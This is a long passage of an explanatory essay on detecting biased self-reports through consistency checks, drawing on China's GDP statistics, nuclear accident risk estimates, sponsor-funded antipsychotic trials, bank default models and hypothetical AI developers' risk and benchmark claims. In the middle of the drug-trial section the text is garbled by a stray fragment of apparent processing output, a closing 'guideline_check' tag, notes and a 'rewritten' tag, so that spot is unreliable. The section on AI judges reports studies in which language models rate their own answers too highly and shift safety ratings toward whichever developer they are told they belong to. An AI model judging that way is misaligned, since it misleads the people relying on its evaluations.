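Stronger evidence comes from where the gap lies. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the local and national accounts item by item. In the mid-1990s, the provinces' sum was 4 to 6 percentage points below the national figure. It overtook the national figure after 2003, and the excess settled at about 5% of GDP. (Chen and colleagues used figures downloaded in 2018, and later revisions may explain why their gap is smaller than the one the newspapers reported.) From 2003 on, the whole excess on the production side was in industry. On the spending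 side, local and national figures for consumption agreed closely, while local figures for investment were far too high. Officials were rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets.

The concentration in industry doesn't rule out double counting by itself, because a company with mills in several provinces is also an industrial company. But *Explaining sectoral discrepancies between national and provincial statistics in China* examined double counting, statistical coverage and methods of data collection, and concluded that they could not explain the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues also checked reported output against value-added tax receipts, which are harder to inflate than survey responses. The provinces that needed the largest corrections to output also tended to need the largest corrections to investment, as one would expect if officials were inflating both.

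The tax records also showed a problem with the national total. The statistics bureau used the same local surveys as the provinces and corrected them with other data. Its corrections were about right until 2007 or 2008. After that, the local figures became less accurate, but the bureau kept subtracting about as much as before. Chen and colleagues estimate that China's true growth rate from 2010 to 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points lower than the official one. The gap between the provincial and national figures barely changed during those years because both were becoming more inflated together. This is shared bias, an error that all the judges make in the same direction, and here it affected the benchmark too. A public body that compiled a national count of AI incidents from the developers' own reports would run the same risk.

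The bureau first responded with discipline and promises. In 2013 it investigated nine cases of false reporting and held 57 statistics staff accountable. *China tries to quell doubts about growth figures with new measures* (Choi, 2019) later reported that the bureau itself would take charge of calculating every province's GDP from early 2020. China's State Council published an announcement that attributed the earlier excess to "different accounting methods" and did not mention inflated figures.

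The sum of China's provincial GDP figures is now slightly below the national figure. In a reply to a member of the public, the National Bureau of Statistics (2022) explained that it counts embassies, the armed forces and some secret or headquarters activities only at the national level. It added that the output of the American states fell short of US GDP by 0.6% in 2018 for similar reasons. So even perfect provincial figures should not add up exactly to the national total, and an observer has to know how much output isn't assigned to any province before calling a mismatch an error.

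The reform made the figures add up, but one office now directs both calculations, so an outsider can learn little about the underlying reports from their agreement. Those reports still seem to be a problem. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes new cases of local falsification, and Il Post's *Quanto fidarsi, e non fidarsi, dei dati economici della Cina* (2026) reports three recent scandals over inflated growth. Similarly, if a trade association adjusted AI developers' figures until they added up, the figures would look better, but the outside body would lose its evidence.

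### Nuclear operators and the accident record

An operator who puts the chance of a severe accident at one in 10,000 a year can run a reactor for a career without learning whether the estimate is right. But the world has more than 400 reactors, and if each carried that risk, we would expect a severe accident about every 25 years, which is often enough to check the estimate.

Operators arrive at such figures by probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut or a burst pipe, and then work out which safety systems would have to fail before the reactor core was damaged. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and all its backup power fails in one such case in 1,000 (both numbers invented), this path leads to core damage once in 20,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of all the paths they have thought of. In 1988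 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every American operator to examine its own plant for severe accidents in this way, so each plant's estimate was made separately. The estimated chance of core damage was typically between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 a year.

We can compare such figures with what happened by multiplying the stated yearly risk by the number of reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Civilian reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident in Japan. At a risk of one in 10,000, we would expect 1.45 accidents with core damage over that time, and at one in 100,000, 0.145. The best-known cases are Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down.

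The table gives the probability of a record at least this bad, if accidents are independent and every reactor carries the stated risk.

| How we count | Stated risk of 1 in 10,000 | Stated risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five damaged reactors | 1.6% | 1 in 2 million |
| Three accidents, with Fukushima as one | 18% | 1 in 2,200 |

The more optimistic figure fails whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three, at least as a figure for the whole world. The less optimistic figure fails only if Fukushima counts as three. One tsunami disabled all three reactors, so their failures were not independent, and the resulting total of five accidents doesn't belong in a formula that assumes independence. But an operator's estimate is for a single reactor, and three reactors were lost, which is a reason to count three.

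Two papers have compared estimated rates of nuclear accidents with the actual record. *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) counted four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or one per 3,625 reactor-years. It left out Three Mile Island because little radioactivity escaped. It rounded the rate down to one in 5,000, which was still about 200 times the rate that a 1990 study by the American regulator gave for meltdowns in which the containment building fails. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) used Bayesian methods and concluded that the record rules out the industry's estimates with very high confidence, even if safety standards have varied over time and between regions.

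Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, object to methods that treat accidents as independent draws at a constant rate. Their model gives more weight to recent years. In it, the estimated risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year rose tenfold after Fukushima, which suggests that the earlier estimate did not rest on much data.

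Much of the dispute is about which accidents to count. A list that includes partial melting and early experimental or military reactors has more than twice as many entries as the five in the table. Among them are accidents at an experimental sodium-cooled reactor near Los Angeles in 1959 and the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, and two at Saint-Laurent in France. Defenders of the industry reply that such reactors have little in common with a modern power station. An analyst who adds these accidents must also add the years that such reactors ran. The decision to leave them out must not be based on how it changes the result.

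The 1990 study covered only five American plants, so its estimates cannot be refuted by the meltdown at Chernobyl, a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. American power stations had run for some 3,500 reactor-years by 2011, with one severe accident, at Three Mile Island. The probability of at least one such accident in that time is 30% if the risk per reactor-year is one in 10,000, and 3.4% if it is one in 100,000. But Three Mile Island happened before the operators made their estimates, and they had changed their plants because of it. Since those estimates, American plants have run for more than 3,000 reactor-years without core damage. The chance of that is about 74% at a risk of one in 10,000, so the record fits the estimates, but it would also fit a risk twice as high.

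Finally, the estimates and the accidents may cover different causes. The American examinations of 1988 at first dealt with failures inside the plant, and the regulator asked about earthquakes and other external hazards, the category that includes tsunamis, only later. An operator could estimate the risk from the paths it had analyzed correctly and still put the total far too low. A check against the accident record would catch this error, which a review of the analyzed paths would miss.

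### Three incidents among five developers

The same calculation works for A to E. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each says its model has at most a 1% chance a year of causing an incident that the outside body defined beforehand, such as an intrusion into a real company's computers that costs more than $10 million to repair. If all five are right, there should be at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 incidents a year on average, or one every 20 years.

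Suppose that three incidents happen in one year. If incidents are independent and occur at a steady rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With an expected count of 0.05, the probability of three or more is about 0.05³/6, or 2 in 100,000. If each developer can have at most one incident a year, the probability is about 1 in 100,000. Either way, it would be hard to keep believing all five statements.

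Pooling also helps when nothing happens. Distinguishing a yearly risk of 1% from one of 5% would take 73 years without an event for a single model, but less than 15 for five independent models.

The assumption that incidents are independent is weak, because AI developers use many of the same software libraries, cloud services and outside contractors, and a trick that gets around one model's safeguards may work on others. Suppose that each developer's 1% has two parts, a 0.5% chance of an incident of its own and a 0.5% chance that a flaw in a shared library causes an incident at all five at once. Every statement is still correct, and the expected count is still 0.05, because expected counts add up whether or not the events are connected. But the chance of three or more incidents in a year is now about 0.5%, which is 250 times as high as before.

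A common cause can raise the probability of three or more incidents in a year to at most 1 in 60, or 1.7%, however the incidents are connected. If such years were more frequent, they alone would bring the average above 0.05 incidents a year. The probability reaches this limit if incidents always come in threes, for example because the same contractor serves three of the five in any given year. Three incidents would therefore still be fair evidence that the stated risks were too low, but far from the near-proof that a probability of 2 in 100,000 suggested.

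| How incidents are connected | Expected incidents a year | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05 | 0.002% |
| Half of each developer's risk comes from one shared flaw | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| Always in threes | 0.05 | 1.7% |

An investigation could settle much of this. If it found that three intrusions all went through one library, the outside body should treat them as one event that hit three developers, and check whether the five statements accounted for such an event. If it found three unrelated causes, the smaller probability would be more accurate.

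The choice of period matters too. Even if all five statements are right, the chance of at least one incident is 4.9% in any given year but 39% over ten years. Someone who waits for a bad year and then tests only that year will quite often find apparent evidence against honest developers. Whoever runs the check has to fix the definition and the period before looking at the events. For the 2026 incidents in which models entered real systems during tests, the check would need a probability that the developers had stated in advance for that kind of event.

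If the answers don't add up to the known total, we still can't tell which developer's figure is wrong. If A had two of the three incidents, A's figure is the most doubtful, but B's may be just as wrong, and B may have been luckier.

### Which AI quantities have a total?

Shares of past incidents are the AI judgments most like the household chores. Suppose a public register lists every incident of a defined kind, and A to E each say what percentage of last year's incidents involved their own models. The shares must add up to 100%, or to less if the register includes other developers' models. As with the steel mill, there must be a rule for deciding whose incident it is. If a company builds a product on A's model and adds a component from B, both A and B might count an incident involving that product, and an outside body that didn't know this would mistake honest answers for exaggeration. More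 probably, each would leave the incident for the other to count, and the shares would add up to too little.

When the question is about blame, self-interest pushes the answers down, while remembering one's own actions pushes them up, as it did for the spouses who admitted to starting the arguments. These two errors could cancel out, so a set of incident shares could add up to exactly 100% and pass the check even though every answer was biased.

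The chances of being first to a milestone also have a maximum total. If ties don't count, at most one developer can be the first whose model passes a certain test, so the true chances for the five developers cannot add up to more than 100%. They may add up to less, because another developer may be first or no model may pass. If the separate answers are 40% for each of the five, they add up to 200%.

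But these are probabilities, and unbiased developers with different private evidence can give answers that add up to more than the known total, just as five developers who had all passed a sometimes lenient evaluation could each be 70% sure of a place in the top two. If unbiased developers share a common prior, only the *average* sum, over everything they might have learned, has to stay within 100%. A sum of 200% or more can therefore occur at most half of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed 100%. One set of answers that adds up to 200% is weak evidence of bias. If the outside body asked about 30 unrelated milestones and the sums averaged 200%, private evidence would be an unlikely explanation.

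Developers' estimates of the absolute risk of a catastrophe can't yet be checked against a usable total. If five developers each state an annual risk of 1%, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.05 a year, but there are no past catastrophes to compare this with, and five risks of 30% would also be arithmetically possible. Outside forecasters could estimate the risk for the industry as a whole, but that would be another judgment, and if it were higher than the developers' sum, either side might be wrong. Less severe incidents can be used for the check instead only if the developers have also stated how probable those are.

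Credit for making AI safer has no known total because nobody has said what a percentage of it would be, which is the same problem the critics raised about world history. Marginal risks, meaning what each system adds compared with a stated baseline, also don't have to sum to the total risk, because a danger that several models create together may not appear in any of the separate figures.

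## Can every developer come out ahead in its own comparisons?

An observer can check comparisons between rivals without knowing any total, because one side's win is the other side's loss. In a well-documented example, drug companies pay for many head-to-head trials, in which some patients take the company's own drug and others take a competitor's. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined such trials of second-generation antipsychotics, the newer drugs for schizophrenia, in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The three claims in the title form a circle, so they can't all be true if "beats" means the same thing each time.

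### Drug trials that favor whoever paid

Heres and colleagues collected 42 trial reports. In 32 of the trials, the maker of one of the drugs being compared had paid some or all of the costs. Thirty of those 32 reports had an abstract, which is the only part many doctors read. The researchers replaced the drug names in the abstracts with "Drug A" and "Drug B", removed the doses, and had two physicians who did not know who had paid rate on a six-point scale which drug came out better. The physicians agreed on the winner every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts it was the sponsor's drug.

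A rate of 90% could arise without bias if the makers of the best drugs had paid for most of the trials. This explanation fails when both makers have paid for trials of the same two drugs. If olanzapine is better than risperidone, it should win whichever maker paid, so with equally many trials from each side, about half should favor the sponsor. Heres and colleagues sorted 21 reports by drug pair and sponsor, and 18 of them favored the sponsor.

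The companies could produce this result without false data, for example by choosing doses that favored their own drugs. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses add side effects but no benefit. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses and sometimes allowed 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Short trials also put a drug that doctors must introduce slowly at a disadvantage against one that patients can take at full strength from the first day.

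The choice of patients matters too. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when several newer drugs were tested against it. Few reports stated whether the trial had excluded patients whom risperidone had already failed to help. Including many of them would make any newer drug look better. Finally, reports often described favorable results in detail but put unfavorable ones in a brief sentence at the end or left them out.

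Heres and colleagues stress that these are only possible causes. To prove that one of them changed a result, someone would have to repeat the trial without it. Selective publication could also produce the pattern. If two drugs are equally good, and each company publishes every trial it wins but only one in nine of those it loses, 90% of the published trials will favor the sponsor, even if every trial was fair.

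` text's source title, if any, and the title has none.
- "A ranking rather than a circle" is brief and answers the section's question, so it stays.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Some of the same researchers later pooled the numerical results of 78 trials with 13,558 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009). Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone and aripiprazole did, and risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine and ziprasidone did. These results form a ranking rather than a circle. Sponsorship had a significant effect in only one pairing, clozapine against risperidone, and the results did not change when the researchers left out the company-funded trials. They also found no sign that companies had held back unfavorable trials.

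The abstracts contradict each other even though the numbers mostly agree. The pooled analysis used one outcome, the change in a standard symptom score, which the researchers had fixed in advance, so a sponsor gained nothing by drawing attention to another. It also excluded trials in which everyone knew which patient was taking which drug, because the team had earlier found that such trials favored the sponsor. Much of the contradiction therefore seems to have come from what the abstracts emphasized. This may not be true of other drugs. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined company-funded trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found that the sponsor's identity was the main factor associated with both the results and the conclusions.

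### Testing whether a loop closes

Circles are only the most obvious sign of inconsistent comparisons. Medical researchers use a more sensitive test in network meta-analysis, which combines trials of three or more treatments. If trials show how much better A is than B, and how much better B is than C, adding the two differences gives an indirect estimate of how much better A is than C. Trials that compare A with C give a direct estimate. The comparisons are consistent if the two estimates agree. *Characteristics of Networks of Interventions* describes the standard version of this test, the Bucher method, which tests whether chance could explain the difference between the direct and indirect estimates.

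We can apply this to three of the fictional developers, with invented numbers. On a fair safety test, A's model would score 66, B's 63 and C's 60. A compares its model with B's, B with C's, and C with A's. Each chooses test conditions that shift the result 4 points in its own favor.

| Comparison | True lead | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 7 |
| B over C | 3 | 7 |
| C over A | −6 | −2 |

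The reports do not form a circle, since they all fit the order A, B, C. But the first two imply that A leads C by 14 points, while C's report puts A's lead at only 2. This 12-point gap is the sum of the three tilts. If a, b and c are the true scores and t is each developer's tilt, the reported leads add up to (a − b + t) + (b − c + t) + (c − a + t) = 3t. The true scores cancel, so an observer can measure the total tilt without knowing how safe any model is. A circle would appear only if each tilt were larger than 6 points, because C would then report a lead over A. As with the flatmates' cleaning, one developer could be responsible for the whole gap.

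A gap can also arise by chance. If each reported lead has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2 points, the gap has a standard error of 2 × √3, or about 3.5 points, and chance would produce a gap of 12 or more points about once in 2,000 times. If each lead's standard error is 5 points, chance would do so about one time in six. *Identifying inconsistency in network meta‐analysis* lists sponsorship bias among the possible causes of such gaps, but notes that tests for inconsistency generally have low power, so they often miss real inconsistency.

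The pooled antipsychotic results pass the test. Olanzapine beat risperidone by 1.9 points on the symptom scale, and risperidone beat quetiapine by 3.2, so olanzapine should beat quetiapine by 5.1. Trials that compared the two directly found a difference of 3.7. If we treat the three results as independent, the reported significance levels imply that the 1.4-point gap has a standard error of at least 1.3, so chance can easily explain it. But this agreement doesn't prove that no sponsor biased its trials, because when the makers of both drugs in a pair pay for trials, their biases favor opposite drugs and partly cancel in the average.

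Honest comparisons can also fail to add up around a loop if they differ in something that affects the result. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) write in *Undertaking network meta-analyses* that the method is valid only if the sets of studies are similar, on average, in all important factors that may affect the relative effects. If the trials of A against B enrolled mostly young patients and the trials of B against C mostly old ones, adding the two differences may not tell us how A and C compare in any group of patients.

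### The 50% rule

Each contest between two models produces one win and one loss, so if every model in a group meets every other model equally often, their win rates must average 50%. For five models, the win rates must add up to 250%. The win rates that developers claim separately can add up to more than this, which could not happen in a real tournament of this kind.

More developers can truthfully claim to be ahead under this rule than under the rule about medians. Suppose E's model loses every contest and the other four split the contests among themselves evenly. Each of those four wins 62.5% of its contests, so four of the five developers can truthfully say that their models win more often than they lose. If all five say it, at least one is wrong. An outside body that collects the percentages can find smaller errors. For example, claims of 60% from four developers and 40% from the fifth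 add up to 280%, which is 30 points too high.

AI models can be used to test this, because researchers and developers often have them judge models' answers, including their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 620 real clinical questions from American physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, with the answers unnamed and in random order. The first column below gives the share of comparisons in which a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's. The second gives our estimate, based on the paper's results, of the share in which the other seven models ranked that model's answer above a competitor's.

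| Model | Win rate by its own judging | Win rate by the other seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Average | 65.2% | 47.8% |

The self-judged win rates average 65.2%, so the set fails the 50% rule by about 15 points. With 620 questions per judge, chance can't explain this gap. Some of the models' judgments also contradict each other directly. Terra won 93.7% of its comparisons by its own judging. Even if it beat the other six models every time, it must have ranked its answer above Opus's on at least 55% of the questions. By the same reasoning, Opus must have ranked its answer above Terra's on at least 95%. So on at least about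 half of the questions, each model ranked its own answer above the other's.

The rule can reveal bias in the group, but one model's win rate is weak evidence that the model is biased. Opus gave itself the highest win rate, 99.4%, but the other judges also ranked its answers first. The two Qwen models had win rates far below 50% and still overrated themselves. Ansari and colleagues could see this only because every model had judged every answer, and such a full set of ratings can help show whose judgment is off.

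Each of the same models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. Ansari and colleagues tested four conversation lengths, and the average self-judged win rate at each was between 56% and 58%, so the excess is smaller but still there. No physician has yet ranked the answers, so some self-rankings may be more accurate than the other judges' rankings.

This check, like the one on shares of blame for incidents, can miss errors in opposite directions because they cancel out. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers. The questions had known correct answers, so the researchers could check how accurately each model rated itself. DeepSeek-V3 put its own win rate against the others at 73%, when it was 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves,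 often preferring a competitor's reasoning when their own answer was right.

### Why AI judges favor their own answers

A judge can fail the check without knowing which answer is its own. Ansari and colleagues first hid the names, and self-preference fell slightly when they revealed them for 200 questions. The judges may prefer a certain style or kind of evidence and write their own answers that way. A developer does something similar when it works hardest on the danger it considers most important and then judges every model on that danger.

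Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found some support for this in older models. GPT-4 agreed with human raters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The researchers could not examine the cause in GPT-4, but most of the open models they tested gave higher marks to text that was easy for them to predict, whoever had written it. A model's own text is usually the easiest for it to predict.

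Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise who wrote each answer. Replacing just two words of a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it when it was wrong. But when they had the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in the judge's style, self-preference rose. With no difference in style left, the judge seems to have chosen the answer it agreed with, which was its own.

A judge that believes a wrong answer will tend to prefer it no matter who gives it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested how much of the bias this explains in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured how strongly it favored its own answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favored that answer just as strongly, authorship did not explain its preference.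 On average, this tendency accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. When they repeated Mahbub and Feng's experiment, the effect disappeared for two of three models and fell from 35.3% to 6.5% for the third, though DeepSeek-V3 was not among them. The remaining self-preference was often larger in stronger models.

A judge's win rate comes out too high by the 50% rule whether the judge favors itself or its own beliefs. But the two biases need different remedies, because hiding the names can't correct a mistaken belief. A judge from another developer might not share that belief.

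Labels alone can also affect ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style by having ten models choose 20 ready-made story elements from a list of 200, then rate the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. A selection scored about 0.4 points higher when it was labeled "your own" than when it was attributed to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. This seems to conflict with the result for revealed names, possibly because Ansari and colleagues showed the judges model names, and a model may not recognize its own.

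Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, discovered by accident that a model's preference for itself can depend on which model it is told it is. On its public website, GPT-4o overwhelmingly matched its own name with positive words and its competitors' names with negative ones. The preference vanished when the researchers used the API. The website's hidden instructions apparently identify the model, and without them GPT-4o readily answered that it was Claude 2.0. The preference returned when the researchers told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, and shifted to Gemini when they told it that it was Gemini.

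The false identity also changed safety ratings. Lehr and colleagues posed as a hospital that was considering a medical chatbot, and asked GPT-4o to rate its safety on a seven-point scale:

| What GPT-4o was told it was | Chatbot powered by GPT | Chatbot powered by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Real differences between the two products can't explain the reversal, because only the judge's supposed identity changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant preference for a Gemini-powered chatbot over a GPT-powered one under its true identity, but it preferred the GPT-powered one when told that it was ChatGPT. The differences are modest and the models are old by now. Still, a developer that uses its own model to grade safety tests should check whether the grader's instructions reveal whose model it is. (All these experiments concern judgments of finished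 work. Whether models can predict their own conduct is another question.)

### Could developers' benchmark tables be circular?

Developers often announce a new model with a table that compares its benchmark scores with its rivals'. These tables resemble company-funded drug trials because the developer chooses the tests, the conditions and the competitors. The studies of drugs and AI judges suggest how an observer could check whether the tables are circular and which innocent explanations to rule out first, but they do not settle the question.

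The simplest explanation is timing. If A's model beats B's in March, and B's next model beats A's in May, both developers' tables can be right because they compare different models. An observer therefore has to track exact versions, and a loop of wins counts as a contradiction only if each model in it stays the same throughout.

Test settings can skew a comparison of AI models as doses can skew a comparison of drugs. A model may score higher if it can reason for longer, use a search engine or make several attempts at each problem. Suppose that the models of A, B and C all score 60 under standard settings and 66 with longer reasoning (invented numbers). Each developer tests its own model with longer reasoning and its rivals' models under standard settings, so each finds its own model 6 points ahead. A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A then add up to 18, when they would add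 up to zero if every model had been tested under the same settings. All the scores are correct, and a footnote may disclose the settings, but a reader who looks only at the ranking would be misled.

The choice of benchmarks can produce a circle even if everyone uses the same settings. Suppose the three models rank as follows (again invented):

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
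| Programming | A | B | C |
| Biology questions | B | C | A |
| Refusing harmful requests | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so each developer can truthfully announce that its model beats a named rival on most benchmarks. These results form a circle because "most benchmarks" is not a single scale. The circle disappears if we compare the models on one benchmark at a time.

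Even a single neutral judge can give circular results. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found groups of three models for which an AI judge preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. If a benchmark relies on such a judge, circular results may come from the judge rather than from any developer. A judge that ranks all the answers at once can't contradict itself in this way, although its ranking may still be biased.

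An observer could adapt the method of Heres and colleagues by removing the names from many such tables, recording which model each one favors, and checking how often the winner is the publisher's own. If developers mostly publish a table when they have just built the best model, they will often win honestly, so the observer would have to calculate loops and win rates from models available at the same time. Heres and colleagues also suggest that a company planning a trial ask its competitor to propose the dose for the competitor's drug. A developer could likewise let its rivals choose the settings for their own models, and publish both sets of scores where they disagree.

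## Do different assessors give the same system the same risk?

The checks so far have mostly compared judgments of different models. An observer can also ask several parties to judge the same model on the same scale and see which give lower figures. If the lower figures tend to come from parties that gain from them, bias is a likely explanation, even though nobody knows the true risk.

Private information can easily explain a single difference. A may put its model's risk at 1% and an outside evaluator may put it at 4% (invented numbers) because they know different things about it. But if both are unbiased and start from a common prior, their estimates must agree on average over many models. In the example of the two coin tosses, someone who has seen the first toss puts the chance of two heads at 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. Those average to 25%, which is the estimate of someone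 who has seen neither toss. The observer should compare averages and not just count who was lower, because an unbiased A will still be a little lower most of the time if its tests rarely find a serious flaw but it raises its estimate sharply when they do.

### Banks that lend to the same borrower

Banking has the best-developed version of this check. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed rules that let large banks use their own risk estimates to work out how much capital they need. One of these estimates is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay in full within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital a bank needs, so the bank gains by being optimistic.

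Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. The chance that the company defaults doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the banks' estimates can be compared directly. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that 15 very large banks gave American supervisors for 14,870 syndicated loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median of the reported estimates, which came from only 2.4 banks on average. With two banks, the median is the midpoint, so if one bank's estimate is too low, the other's looks too high, and both are equally far from the median.

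The most optimistic bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and the most cautious bank's were 69% above it. The optimistic banks tended to be short of capital. Supervisors measure a bank's capital by its Tier 1 ratio, which is its core capital divided by its assets after weighting them for risk. When a bank's ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probabilities were on average 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the median, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. Over whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point.

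Such gaps matter financially because a lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank needs. Plosser and Santos calculate that lowering a typical estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the loan's risk weight from 90% to 75%. If a bank needs capital equal to 8% of its weighted assets, it then needs $6 million of capital for a $100 million loan instead of $7.2 million.

Low capital and low estimates could also go together for innocent reasons, and Plosser and Santos tested several. The capital rules would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a bank that lowers its estimates raises its capital ratio, so optimistic banks should look well capitalized. Lack of skill would make estimates inaccurate, but not in one direction. A bold bank might choose to hold little capital and also sincerely expect few defaults, so the researchers compared each bank with itself at other times, and the link with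 capital remained.

Selection is harder to rule out. A bank that keeps only the loans it considers safe will be more optimistic about them than its partners are, even if it is honest. But banks that lead a syndicate also take part for the fees and to keep the borrower as a client, so selection should affect their estimates less. When Plosser and Santos looked only at lead banks and newly made loans, the link with capital was stronger than in the whole sample.

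The pattern was also stronger for loans that made up a large part of a bank's portfolio, where the bank had more to gain, and weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about whom outsiders know more. For a given reported default probability, banks with less capital charged higher interest, which suggests that they thought the loans were riskier than they had reported. The evidence for this last result is weaker than for the others, because only eight banks had enough loans to test. In the 2018 journal version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos conclude that banks underreport risk.

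Finding a bias that banks share requires comparing their estimates with actual defaults. Plosser and Santos cite a German study by Markus Behn and colleagues that did this. Banks gave lower default probabilities to loans whose capital requirements depended on the bank's own model than to loans under a standard formula, yet the loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often.

### When honest lenders disagree

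In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) examined 659 syndicated loans that nine large American banks held in May 2011. When two banks shared a loan, the default probabilities they assigned to it differed by more than 0.17 percentage points in about half the pairs, although the median probability was only 0.36%. In more than a tenth of the pairs, they differed by more than one percentage point.

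Most of this spread did not come from banks being consistently high or low. In Firestone and Rezende's 1,795 estimates, only three banks differed significantly from the median bank, by −0.62, −0.33 and +0.45 points. Plosser and Santos found similar extremes, −0.32 and +0.47, but in about 150,000 estimates. In the smaller sample, noise could easily hide a bias of a few tenths of a point.

The nine banks disagreed more consistently about loss given default, the share of a loan a bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. One bank's figures averaged 12.8 percentage points below the median bank's, and another's averaged 17.4 points above. Required capital is proportional to loss given default, so the most cautious bank would need about twice as much capital as the most optimistic one for the same loans.

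Firestone and Rezende give several reasons why such differences may be legitimate. Banks differ in how well they recover money from a failing borrower, so their true losses may differ. They also make different accounting choices that the rules allow, such as which interest rate to use when discounting late repayments. And they have less evidence about losses, because it comes only from loans that have already defaulted. Banks that were low on one measure did not tend to be low on the other, though we might expect them to be if some banks simply lowered all their estimates.

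The size of the differences between assessors' estimates is therefore a poor guide to bias. Plosser and Santos found no significant link between banks' capital and their estimates of loss given default, the measure on which the banks that Firestone and Rezende studied differed most consistently. They did find a link between capital and estimates of default probability, where banks should have had less reason to differ.

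In Firestone and Rezende's data, banks held larger shares of the loans on which they expected smaller losses. This pattern fits both sincere judgment and bias. The banks may have bought more of what they sincerely thought safe, or they may have lowered the estimates for their largest holdings, where doing so saves the most capital. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, also studies the different default probabilities that lenders report for the same loan, and connects them with credit models, incentives and private information, which can all affect the estimates for a single loan.

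### What supervisors do with an outlier

Banks form syndicates for business reasons, so supervisors can't choose which banks they compare unless they set the portfolio themselves. Britain's Financial Services Authority had banks rate a common hypothetical portfolio in 2011, and the Basel Committee ran a similar international exercise soon afterward. The Committee found that banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but disagreed on how high the risk was, so comparing only their rankings would have missed most of the disagreement.

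Under the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, banks that use their own models submit risk estimates for benchmark portfolios at least once a year, and the European Banking Authority compares them. For large companies and other borrowers that seldom default, the comparison relies on estimates from several banks for the same borrowers. For mortgages and small firms, there are enough defaults to check the estimates against actual outcomes as well.

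The national supervisor must find out why an outlier bank differs from its peers before requiring it to change its figures. The supervisor must take corrective action if the bank's method clearly understates the capital it needs and differences in the underlying risks don't explain the gap. Under the directive, supervisors must also avoid pushing banks toward one preferred method or encouraging herd behavior. Plosser and Santos share this worry. A bank that knows about the comparison may report what it expects the others to report, which would narrow the spread without making any estimate more accurate.

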